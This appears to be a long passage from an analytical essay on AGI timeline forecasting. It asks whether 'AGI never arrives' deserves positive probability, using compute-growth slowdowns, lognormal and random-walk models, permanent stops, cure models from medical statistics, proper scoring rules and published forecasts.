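Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, starts from Carnap's system and adds a rule that corrects the method as uniform evidence accumulates. An endless run of identical observations then has a positive probability. By the product formula, the chances of an exception at each observation must therefore have a finite sum. In a forecast of AGI, the correction would have the same effect as giving "never" some probability from the start.

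In *The Success Theory of Confirmation*, Kuipers allows evidence to confirm a hypothesis whose probability is zero. On such a theory, each year without AGI could support "AGI never arrives" even for someone who gives that hypothesis zero prior probability. But this support wouldn't change the forecast, because the hypothesis would still have zero probability.

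## The view that the chance fades because effort stops growing

The yearly chance of AGI can also fall without anyone learning anything from past failures. AI has advanced largely because companies have put more computing power and more researchers into it every year. On this view, the yearly chance is high while those inputs grow quickly and falls when their growth slows, even if AGI is possible and no harder than people thought.

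Drilling for oil at an unknown depth is similar. Each extra metre might reach the oil, but leaving a drill stopped at 3,000 metres for another year will not. The chance of striking oil in a given year depends on how many new metres the crew drills that year.

### This decade, or a lower chance per year

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that it was "either this decade or bust" for AGI. Patel explained that "bust" meant a lower chance per year. The compute behind the leading AI systems had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade. Patel argued that this couldn't continue beyond 2030, because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that could go into training. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones, so the yearly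 chance of AGI would collapse.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar role, for example as well as a video editor who learns a client's preferences over six months. If it took longer, the world might look fairly normal until the 2030s or even the 2040s. On the Limitless Podcast, Patel suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. The other 40% includes both later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

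*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), describes the bottlenecks in more detail. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced chip-making capacity, so their output can't grow much longer by taking capacity from phones. After that, making more chips will require more factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. Even at full capacity, ASML might support growth in chip output of only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, compute for AI would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold growth recently.

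The supply of researchers has limits too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and it can't keep growing tenfold every four years for long. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and researchers slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. If AI can't contribute to AI research by 2028–2032, 80,000 Hours expects the yearly chance of AI reaching that point to fall substantially.

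The article's own rough probabilities imply a milder fall at first. They are 40% for transformative AI within the next few years, 30% for a later date before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If "the next few years" means up to the end of 2029, the yearly chance is about 15% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035, so any steep drop would have to come later. The article warns that its probabilities could easily move by 25 percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 11% may mean little.

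### AI as a new supply of researchers

Patel changed position in November 2026. Earlier that year, Patel would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

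Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits these models even better than mathematics does, because AI companies care mainly about whether a new method works and can test that directly. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

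Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that some measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Patel adds that improvements tend to spread between tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation. But Patel accepts that GPT-6 still can't do a video editor's job, so AI hasn't yet passed Patel's own test from 2025.

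The new forecast is consistent with the June 2025 reasoning. If AI can do research, the research workforce can grow with the number of chips instead of the number of trained people, so effort can keep growing after human recruitment slows. Patel now expects AI to reach this point before the slowdown. If it doesn't, the argument for a lower yearly chance in the 2030s still applies. That argument matters more to a forecaster like Ege Erdil. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and has a median of 2040 for full automation.

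### Forecasts with slower growth

One measure of input growth has already slowed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It also reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord lists "Assuming inputs keep scaling at the same rate" as one of fourteen common mistakes. Early growth in compute came partly from spending more money and moving existing chip capacity to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. New factories take time to build. Human training data is also limited, since a year of new books and scientific papers adds little to everything people have already written.

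Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a century. The highlights in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* set a demanding definition of transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. Ord's warning about inputs therefore leads to a wide range of dates, without a separate probability that transformative AI never arrives.

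Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the size of the delay. In their model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete, is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the model projects that AI agents will reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown.

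As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The algorithms are nearly the same within each family. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top. With only two families, this is fairly weak support. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer.

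The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also built slower growth into its *AI Futures Model* (2025), as it expects limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Compared with the group's previous model, slower growth in compute and labour delayed the median date for fully automated coding by about a year.

The slowdown affects later stages as well. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a reader noticed that a small change to one setting lengthened the gap between automated coding and superintelligence from 2.7 years to over four. One of the developers guessed that the change had delayed automated coding until around 2040, when compute was growing more slowly. Changing a different setting so that automated coding arrived at the same date produced the same four-year gap, which supported the guess.

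### Counting increases in compute instead of years

All of these forecasts describe slower growth, which isn't the same as no growth. To see the difference, replace calendar years with a trial based on compute, as Davidson does in some models. Suppose that each 1% rise in the compute of the largest training run is one trial. Going from C₀ to C then takes

ln(C/C₀) / ln 1.01

trials. Fourfold growth gives about 139 trials a year, every year. Growth of 50% a year gives 41. A slowdown from one to the other cuts the yearly number of trials by 71%, but it then stays at 41 for as long as the growth continues.

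With linear growth, compute rises by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. The total number of trials grows like the logarithm of time, so it still has no limit. If compute reaches a permanent plateau, the trials stop and their total is finite.

For example, suppose that compute rises fourfold a year for four years and then never rises again. It ends at 256 times its starting level, after about 557 trials. Let the chance of AGI on the next trial be 1/1,000, with one virtual success, so that by the semi-informative prior the chance falls to 1/(1,000 + n) after n more failures. The probability that all 557 trials fail is

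999/(999 + 557) = 64%

The probability that the event never occurs is also 64%. This figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because the 1/1,000 chance is arbitrary. Most of the 64% comes from the trials stopping, since the probability would still be 57% if the chance stayed at 1/1,000 on every trial.

The table compares the plateau with other paths after the same four years. On the linear path, compute rises each year by half its level at the end of year four.

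| Compute after year four | No AGI after 10 years | No AGI after 100 years | No AGI after 1,000 years | Probability of never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises fourfold a year | 42% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Rises 50% a year | 55% | 18% | 2.4% | 0 |
| Rises linearly | 59% | 51% | 46% | 0 |
| Stays level | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The change from fourfold to 50% growth is enough to produce the sharp drop that Patel described in 2025. The yearly chance falls from 9.0% in year four to 2.6% in year five. But AGI is still certain to arrive eventually, because the trials never end.

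The linear path is much closer to the border. The number of trials per year falls like 1/t, and the chance per trial falls like 1/ln t because failures accumulate. The yearly chance therefore falls like 1/(t ln t), whose total is infinite, but only just. A forecaster would have trouble telling this path from a plateau, since the two differ by only five percentage points after ten years.

Real growth could easily move from one path to another. For example, if factories make the same number of chips every year, the world's stock of chips grows linearly at first, then stops growing once old chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive.

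Taken literally, the zeros in the last column require growth that nobody could sustain. At 50% a year, compute would increase by a factor of 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 450 years. If compute must reach a ceiling of M times today's level, the probability of never in this illustration is

999/(999 + 100.5 ln M)

The probability that the event never occurs is 42% if compute is capped at a million times today's level and 13% if it is capped at 10^30 times. The probability remains substantial even with an enormous cap because each tenfold increase in compute adds only 231 trials.

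### Better algorithms on the same chips

The drill comparison may be too pessimistic about plateaus. Researchers with a fixed number of chips can still run new experiments and find algorithms that use the chips better. If this work counts as trials, the trials can continue after compute plateaus.

Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of ideas that shows what might happen. Let A be the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of compute, and E the compute available for experiments. Then

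dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where β and λ are positive. A higher β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. If E stays level from some date on, the solution is

A = A₀(1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate of A at the start of the plateau. That growth rate falls towards zero like 1/t, but A itself grows without limit. If each 1% rise in A × C, the *effective compute*, counts as a trial, their total is infinite and AGI is certain after all.

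Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms currently improve about 3.5-fold a year. If β is 1, a century on the plateau would then multiply A by about 126. That adds roughly 486 trials, fewer than four years of fourfold annual growth in compute would add. Their simpler rule makes time-horizon growth proportional to compute growth, so it would give no progress on a plateau. It is a good approximation while inputs grow quickly, but it leaves out the slow improvement that determines whether AGI is certain.

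Algorithmic efficiency may also have a limit. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* limits how much more efficient algorithms can become than they were in 2023, and efficiency growth approaches zero as they near that limit. If both algorithmic efficiency and compute are limited, the total number of trials is finite. AGI can then arrive only if the best algorithms people can find are good enough to produce it on the largest computers they will ever build.

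The AI Futures Project's post gives no probability that AGI never arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, gave a 6% chance in December 2025 that there would still be no AGI in 2050, which again includes both the chance that it arrives later and the chance that it never does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that the group has since published a new forecast.

The model's equations, as a reader summarised them in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, suggest there is no chance that automated coding never arrives. Software efficiency follows the same equation as A above, and automated coding arrives when effective compute reaches a fixed level. Slower growth in inputs delays its arrival but can't prevent it as long as some research continues. The summary omits the model's limits on how good AI can become at choosing experiments, but those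 would slow research without stopping it. Automated coding might never arrive only if research ended or software efficiency had a separate ceiling.

### Lognormal forecasts

In the 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel also described AGI timelines as "very lognormal". A waiting time is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. In such a distribution, the most likely dates are early, with a long tail of late ones.

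Suppose a very wide forecast has a median of seven years, and the logarithm of the waiting time has a standard deviation of 2. The hazard rate is 15% a year after one year, 5.7% after seven, 2.5% after 25 and 0.9% after a century.

Despite this decline, a lognormal forecast leaves no probability of never. Every value of a normal distribution is a finite number, so every waiting time is finite as well. The hazard rate gives the same answer. With a median of m and a standard deviation of σ for the logarithm, it is eventually close to

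h(t) ≈ ln(t/m)/(σ²t)

This hazard rate falls more slowly than 1/t, so its total over time is infinite. In the example, the probability of no AGI is 9% after a century and 0.7% after a thousand years. "Lognormal" and "bust" are therefore different forecasts, unless "bust" only means a lower chance per year, as Patel said.

A lognormal distribution can still imply that AGI may never arrive if it describes the compute AGI needs instead of the arrival date. Suppose the median requirement is 1,000 times today's level, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If compute grows without limit, it will eventually meet any requirement. But if it stops growing at 256 times today's level, there is a 62% chance that AGI needs more than that and never arrives.

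### A random walk towards a barrier

Effort can also fall. 80,000 Hours recalls that AI was "famously dead" in the early 2000s, before ideas from the 1970s and 1980s succeeded with more data and compute. Suppose AGI needs funding or political support to reach a certain level, called the barrier, and this support drifts up and down. AGI arrives when support first reaches the barrier.

Let x be the distance to the barrier at the start. Each year the distance changes randomly with a standard deviation of σ. If there is no drift in either direction, the probability that support hasn't reached the barrier by a late time t is close to

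S(t) ≈ (x/σ) √(2/(πt))

The survival probability S(t) tends to zero, so the event is certain to occur eventually. But S(t) falls only like 1/√t, so the expected wait is infinite. The hazard rate approaches 1/(2t), which makes this another forecast on the border between an event that must occur and one that may never occur.

Now suppose that the distance also grows by v a year on average (v is a speed here, not the number of virtual successes). Let r(x) be the probability of ever reaching the barrier from distance x. To cover a distance of x + y, the walk must first cover y and then x, so r(x + y) = r(x)r(y). This means that r(x) = exp(−kx) for some k. Over a short time dt, the drift multiplies the average of r by 1 − kv dt, and the random movement multiplies it by 1 + ½k²σ² dt. The average can't change, because r already takes account of everything that may happen later. The two effects must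 therefore cancel, which gives k = 2v/σ² and

P(never) = 1 − exp(−2vx/σ²)

With x = 10 and σ = 5, the walk without drift has an even chance of reaching the barrier within nine years and a 16% chance of not having reached it after a century. If the walk drifts away from the barrier by 1 a year, the probability that it never reaches it is 55%. With a drift of 0.1 a year, that probability is 8%. Over a century, the smaller drift adds only 10 to the distance, while the random changes typically move the walk by about 50 in either direction.

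This mechanism describes funding and politics better than scientific knowledge, because researchers rarely forget what they have learned. A collapse in funding might leave behind better algorithms and chips, so the next revival would need less support to succeed. If the support needed falls faster than actual support tends to decline, the event is again certain to happen eventually.

### Permanent stops

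Human extinction or a lasting ban could end the attempts altogether. Suppose AGI has a constant hazard of 1/300 a year as long as research continues, and a permanent stop has a constant hazard of 1/1,000 a year. Whichever comes first prevents the other. The probability that the stop comes first is its share of the combined hazard:

P(never) = (1/1,000) / (1/300 + 1/1,000) = 3/13 = 23%

The finite-total test needs the yearly chance of AGI given only that AGI hasn't arrived. The 1/300 figure also assumes that there has been no stop, so that AGI is still possible. It is easy to use 1/300 in the test by mistake and conclude that the chance of AGI never arriving is zero, because adding up 1/300 forever gives an infinite total.

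This is because the hazard rate in the test is calculated over all cases without AGI so far, including those in which a stop has already happened and the chance is therefore zero.

| Years from now | Hazard if AGI is still possible | Share of no-AGI cases in which it is still possible | Hazard given only no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 100% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.33% | 89% | 0.30% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 62% | 0.21% |
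| 1,000 | 0.33% | 5% | 0.02% |

The last column has a finite total of ln(13/3), or 1.47, and exp(−1.47) is 23%, as it should be. Medical statisticians treat death from another cause the same way when they study how many patients ever relapse. They call the rate in the second column the *cause-specific hazard* and the rate in the last column the *subdistribution hazard*.

Extinction makes this mistake especially easy to make. Anyone making a forecast in the year 3000 will know that humanity isn't extinct. If only extinction can stop work on AGI, that person will still give AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving the following year. The forecasts people make each year would therefore never decline, even though today's probability that AGI never arrives is 23%. The test should use the chances that someone would assign today to each future year, including years when humanity may be extinct.

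A permanent stop also changes forecasts in which the chance of AGI is falling for other reasons. In Davidson's central case for yearly trials, adding a constant 1/1,000 hazard of such a stop from 2027 raises the probability that AGI never arrives from zero to about 40%. This figure is higher than 23% because slower progress towards AGI leaves more time for the stop to happen first.

Bans leave a chance that AGI never arrives only if they last. Ord tells Wiblin that a moratorium on superintelligence would be better than a pause, because a pause implies that development restarts automatically, while a moratorium stays until society decides to lift it. Ord thinks a long moratorium might become normal and easier to maintain, but might also leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race once it ends. If every stop in the example is a ban with a 1% chance of repeal each year, AGI is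 again certain to arrive eventually, and the average wait rises only from 300 to 330 years.

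## Whether evidence can tell never from very late

Atoms of bismuth-209 decay so slowly that physicists long thought they never did. In 2003 a team in France measured their half-life at about 19 billion billion years, more than a billion times the age of the universe.

Forecasters of AGI can disagree in the same way. Suppose one gives a 20% probability to the yearly chance of AGI arriving being exactly zero, while another gives the same 20% to a yearly chance of one in a million. Only the first thinks AGI may never arrive, but centuries could pass without AGI and still not show which forecaster is right.

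### Zero and one in a million

Let w be the weight that the two forecasters place differently, ε the tiny yearly chance and G(n) the survival probability under everything else they believe. After n years, their survival probabilities are

w + (1 − w)G(n) and w(1 − ε)^n + (1 − w)G(n)

The terms with G(n) cancel, so the difference is w(1 − (1 − ε)^n), which is at most wnε. With w at 20% and ε at one in a million, the difference is 0.02 percentage points after 1,000 years.

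In the table, the other 80% follows Davidson's central case for yearly trials.

| Years from the first trial | No AGI yet, 20% on zero | No AGI yet, 20% on one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 84.824% | 84.822% |
| 1,000 | 38.41% | 38.39% |
| 100,000 | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0% | 7.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 20.0% | 0.003% |
| Forever | 20% | 0 |

For any period, however long, a small enough ε makes the difference between the columns negligible. So for every forecast with a point mass at zero, there is another that makes almost the same predictions for as long as anyone keeps records, but in which AGI is certain to arrive eventually.

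Failures barely help distinguish a yearly chance of zero from a chance of one in a million. By Bayes' rule, n yearly failures multiply the odds of "zero" against "one in a million" by 1/(1 − ε)^n, where ε is one in a million. After 70 failures that factor is 1.00007, and reaching a factor of 20 would take about three million years. Failures are evidence against larger yearly chances, so they shift probability from the other 80% to the disputed 20%. But how that 20% divides between zero and the tiny chance depends almost entirely on how the forecaster divided it at the start.

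Under Haldane's rule, a long run of failures makes "never" nearly certain only because the rule assumes that a chance above zero is very unlikely to be tiny. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula. If the prior for a nonzero chance has one virtual success and α virtual failures, n failures multiply the odds of "never" by n/α + 1. Their example is Goldbach's conjecture, which computers have checked for about 2 × 10^18 even numbers without finding an exception. These checks multiply the odds that there is no exception by about 2 × 10^18 if α = 1, as in Haldane's rule, but by only 1.02 if α = 10^20, which assumes that any exceptions are extremely rare.

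Very long records have misled people in mathematics. A standard estimate of the number of primes below x, the logarithmic integral, is too high for every x that anyone has checked directly. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many x.

### Why thousands of patients don't solve the problem

AGI is a single case, and having more cases may not be enough to tell never from very late. Medical statisticians have data on thousands of patients and still struggle to tell a cure from a late relapse. In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) state that estimating the cure fraction requires a study to last beyond the latest date on which an uncured patient could relapse. If it ends sooner, the data are the same for a patient who is cured and one who will relapse after the study. The estimated cure fraction may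 then be too high (*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time in cure*, 2026).

A common test of whether a study has lasted long enough is based on the quiet period after the last relapse. If that period lasted two years, the test counts the relapses in the two years up to and including the last one. A large study needs only three to pass. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues note that studies can pass this test too often.

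In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 patients, none of whom were cured. The patients' hazard rate rose and fell in waves, coming close to zero around times 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5. When follow-up ended between times 2 and 3, during the first lull, the formal tests indicated both a cured group and sufficient follow-up, and a standard model estimated the cured share at 56% in one half of the patients and 54% in the other. With follow-up extended to between times 6 and 7, the tests were just as positive, but the estimates fell to about 25%.

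The waves are artificial, but real survival curves can also look flat while events are still happening. In many cancer trials, doctors check for progression only at scheduled visits, so any progression between visits doesn't lower the curve until the next one. A forecaster who watched AI only during a lull in funding would have had a similar problem.

Nobody could run the test for AGI, because it needs a last event to measure from and AGI hasn't occurred. Rodríguez points out more generally that if an event hasn't occurred, we may be unable to tell whether it ever will.

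### What a score at a closing date can measure

Scores from forecasting sites can't distinguish an event that happens after a question closes from one that never happens. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) closes on 24 December 2199. In 2025 its forecasters as a group gave a median date of July 2032 and a 1.4% probability to dates after 2199.

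That 1.4% could represent AGI arriving in the 23rd century, AGI never arriving, or a mixture of the two. Forecasters who agree about every date up to 2199 will get identical scores whatever happens, even if they disagree completely about how to divide the remaining probability between later dates and never. Moving the closing date to the year 3000 would leave the same problem for dates after that.

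Metaculus also restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Someone who thinks an event is impossible therefore has to enter the same figure as someone who gives it one chance in 1,000.

Removing the closing date would help little. Metaculus uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability (or, for dates, the probability density) that the forecaster gave to what happened. This score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. Suppose an event is certain to happen, and a forecaster starts with the right probabilities for its date but wrongly moves 1% of the total to "never", leaving every date with 99% of its correct density. The forecaster loses ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, however late the event comes. Detecting such a small loss would take a great many completed events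 of the same kind.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a similar result for every proper score. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a much heavier tail. Mixing a share λ of F into G worsens a forecaster's average score by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed amount. This penalty shrinks to zero with λ, but the far tail of the mixture has the wrong shape for any λ above zero. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that using many scores together doesn't solve the problem. They propose checking directly whether extreme outcomes occur as often as forecast, and test this on European rainfall. The check requires many extreme outcomes, which rainfall records provide, but AGI can arrive for the first time only once.

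### Three percentiles and a missing remainder

Published forecasts often consist of three dates. In 2026 the quartiles on Metaculus for the same AGI question were March 2028, November 2030 and October 2036. This leaves a 25% probability that AGI arrives after October 2036 or never arrives, so the three dates are consistent with any probability of never from zero to 25%.

Analysts often fill gaps in the evidence by fitting a curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes a large survey in which each AI researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each researcher's answers. If they choose an ordinary distribution such as the lognormal, the fitted forecast includes zero probability that the event never happens, whatever the researcher believed.

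A survey can avoid part of this problem by first asking whether the event will happen by some date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. For the date, if it does happen before 2100, the medians of the experts' quartiles were 2039, 2050 and 2065. AGI here means a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

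The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast without repeating the condition. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, so even odds come around 2057. (Combining medians from different questions like this is only approximate.)

The experts' answers don't determine how the remaining 20% splits between AGI after 2100 and no AGI ever, because they fit both a constant and a falling hazard rate after 2100. On these figures, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived halves between 2065 and 2100, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 2% a year. If that rate continued after 2100, the probability of never would be zero. If the rate instead halved every 35 years from 2100, the total hazard after 2100 would be 1, and the probability of never would be 20% × exp(−1), or 7.4%.

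### Evidence about causes

Since the record of failures can't settle the question, the evidence has to be about why AGI does or doesn't arrive.

A proof of impossibility would justify a chance of exactly zero. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that no computer program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, so no such program will ever be written. A proof about AGI would need to cover everything that counts as AGI under the forecaster's definition, which is difficult because human brains already do the tasks. A forecaster who was only 99% sure that the proof was correct would put a point mass of 99% at zero and could distribute the other 1% in any way.

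If the inputs are known to end, the event may never occur even if every attempt could have succeeded, as with the plateaus in computing power. The dispute between zero and one in a million also matters much less. If research is certain to end for good after 1,000 years, the probability of never is 38.41% for one forecaster and 38.39% for the other (second row of the table).

People can sometimes observe an irreversible stop. Putter and Andersen give the example of 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. We know without further waiting that those 343 will never relapse. A cure model that treated these deaths as if the patients had left the study suggested, though not with statistical significance, that patients over 30 were more likely to be cured. In fact, they were more likely to die before they could relapse. Putter and Andersen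 recommend estimating the rates of relapse and death from what happened during the study, instead of estimating who would never relapse.

A forecaster of AGI could likewise estimate the yearly chances of extinction and of a lasting ban. But whether a stop is irreversible also depends on the whole future. When the last passenger pigeon died in 1914, it must have seemed impossible that another would ever hatch, yet biologists have since begun trying to recreate the species by editing the genes of living pigeons. Similarly, a ban on AGI isn't permanent if it has even a one-in-a-million chance of repeal each year.

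Understanding the mechanism can help long before the event occurs. Physicists had calculated from atomic masses that the decay of bismuth-209 would release energy, so they suspected that it decays. In medicine, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend asking clinical experts whether a cure is plausible before anyone looks at the survival curve. In acute myeloid leukaemia, for example, doctors usually consider five-year survivors cured, although late relapses are possible.

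This kind of knowledge usually supports a very low chance of a late event, but not zero. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) notes that relapse after 10 or 20 years is very rare in some cancers but not impossible. Medical statisticians have partly responded by loosening their definition of "cured". One method that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe accepts a cure model if the estimated cured share is above 2.5% and the survival probability of uncured patients at the end of the study is less than 5% of that of all patients. That is sensible for planning treatment, but an AGI forecaster who loosened "never" in the same way would no longer be estimating the chance that AGI never arrives.

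### When the difference matters to a decision

Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays $1 million on the day AGI arrives. The two forecasters disagree only about the 20%. If it stands for a yearly chance of zero, that part of the policy is worthless. If it stands for a constant hazard rate ε of one in a million a year, and the buyer discounts future money at a rate r, that part is worth

$1,000,000 × 20% × ε/(ε + r)

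| How the buyer values the future | Extra value if the chance is one in a million instead of zero |
|---|---|
| Discounted at 3% a year | $6.67 |
| No discounting, but the policy expires after 1,000 years | $200 |
| No discounting, but a 0.01% chance each year that the insurer fails | $1,980 |
| Counted in full, forever | $200,000 |

With 3% discounting, the other 80% of the forecast makes the policy worth about $74,000 at the first trial, so a difference of $6.67 won't change anyone's decision. Without discounting, the policy is worth $800,000 to the first forecaster and $1 million to the second, so only the second should buy it at a price of $900,000.

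The same applies to someone who is deciding whether to pay for a safeguard that is useful only if AGI eventually arrives, and who values people in the distant future as much as people today. But half of the extra $200,000 comes from payments more than 693,000 years away. To count the full $200,000, the buyer has to believe that AI research and the insurer could both last that long.

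## Whether continued failure should lower the yearly chance of AGI

A bicycle lock with three dials has 1,000 combinations. If a thief tries each in turn, the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the lock. After 900 failures the next has a 1 in 100 chance, and after 999 failures the last one is certain to work. Each failure makes success on the next attempt more likely, because the thief knows that the right combination is among those left.

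A gambler who keeps losing at a slot machine lowers their estimate of the chance of winning. The three views of AGI all assume that the yearly chance falls, either because forecasters learn from failure as the gambler does or because effort stops growing. In some reasonable models of AGI, the chance instead rises after each failure, at least for a while, as it does when someone tries a lock's combinations one by one.

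### If AGI needs several achievements

AGI may need several independent achievements, such as a reliable memory and the ability to plan. Davidson models this by giving each achievement its own semi-informative prior. In this model, AGI arrives when researchers complete the last one.

Take three achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success. The probability that researchers manage a particular one within n years is n/(99 + n), so the probability that they manage all three is

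(n/(99 + n))³

In the first year this is one in a million, because all three would have to succeed at once. The table compares the model with Davidson's central case for yearly trials, which has a single goal and a first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Years without AGI | Chance next year, three achievements | Chance next year, single goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.32% |
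| 70 | 0.19% | 0.27% |
| 135 | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| 1,000 | 0.083% | 0.077% |
| 10,000 | 0.0098% | 0.0097% |

When AGI requires three achievements, the yearly chance rises for about 135 years and then slowly falls. A year without AGI gives researchers time to complete some of the achievements, but it also suggests that at least one is hard. At first the extra time matters more. After 1,000 years without AGI, researchers have probably completed everything except one very hard achievement, so the model behaves like the one with a single goal. The yearly chance in both columns ends up falling like 1/n, so AGI is still certain eventually.

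Given no AGI by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 2.0% if AGI requires three achievements and 2.6% if it is treated as one goal. Davidson also found that models with several achievements mainly lower the chance in the early decades and give similar figures for 2036. The models include no assumption about how many achievements are already complete. Someone who knew that researchers had completed two of the three by the end of 2026 would put the chance of AGI in 2027 at 1/170, or 0.6%, three times the figure in the table.

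Davidson also considers versions in which researchers can't start one part until they have finished the previous one, which lowers the early chances of AGI further.

Requiring more achievements for AGI also makes it more likely that at least one of them is impossible. If each of the three achievements independently has a 5% chance of being impossible, the probability that AGI never arrives is about 14%.

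### If the compute requirement lies within a known range

Another of Davidson's models treats the amount of compute that AGI needs as *log-uniform*, meaning that its logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere within some range. Every tenfold increase in compute within the range then has the same initial chance of being the one that produces AGI.

Suppose AGI requires at most twelve more tenfold increases in compute, and each is equally likely to be the one that is enough. The first has a 1/12 chance. If it fails, the second has a 1/11 chance, and if the first eleven fail, the last is certain to work, just as when someone tries the twelve combinations of a bicycle lock one by one. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it recently has for leading language models, the yearly chance of AGI starts at 5.8% and reaches 14% after ten years without AGI. All twelve increases would take about 17 years.

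AGI is certain in this model because the forecaster assumes that the most compute in the range is enough to build it. If compute stopped growing after six of the twelve increases, the probability that AGI never arrives would be 50%.

The forecaster could also give a 20% weight to AGI being impossible with any amount of compute. The chance that the next tenfold increase produces AGI would then be 6.7% at first, 11% after six failures and 25% after eleven. After the twelfth failure, it would drop to zero. So the chance can rise with every failure for many years even if the forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI will never arrive.

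Under Davidson's ordinary formula, each failure lowers the chance of AGI per trial, but the yearly chance can still rise if rapid growth in compute means more trials per year. Davidson's central inputs give a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if each trial is a calendar year and 15% if each trial is an increase in compute, largely because Davidson expected compute to grow quickly.

### Reading the yearly chance off a forecast

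Some current forecasts also have a yearly chance that rises before it falls. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) divides this forecast into US presidential terms. The chance that such AI arrives in a given term, if it hasn't arrived earlier, is the term's probability divided by the probability remaining at its start. For the next term, that is 35/72, or about 49%.

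| Period | Probability | Chance if it hasn't arrived before | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 11% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | 10% |
| Later or never | 24% | unknown | unknown |

The jump from 28% to 49% exaggerates the rise because the current term had less than three years left when Ord wrote. The last column corrects for this.

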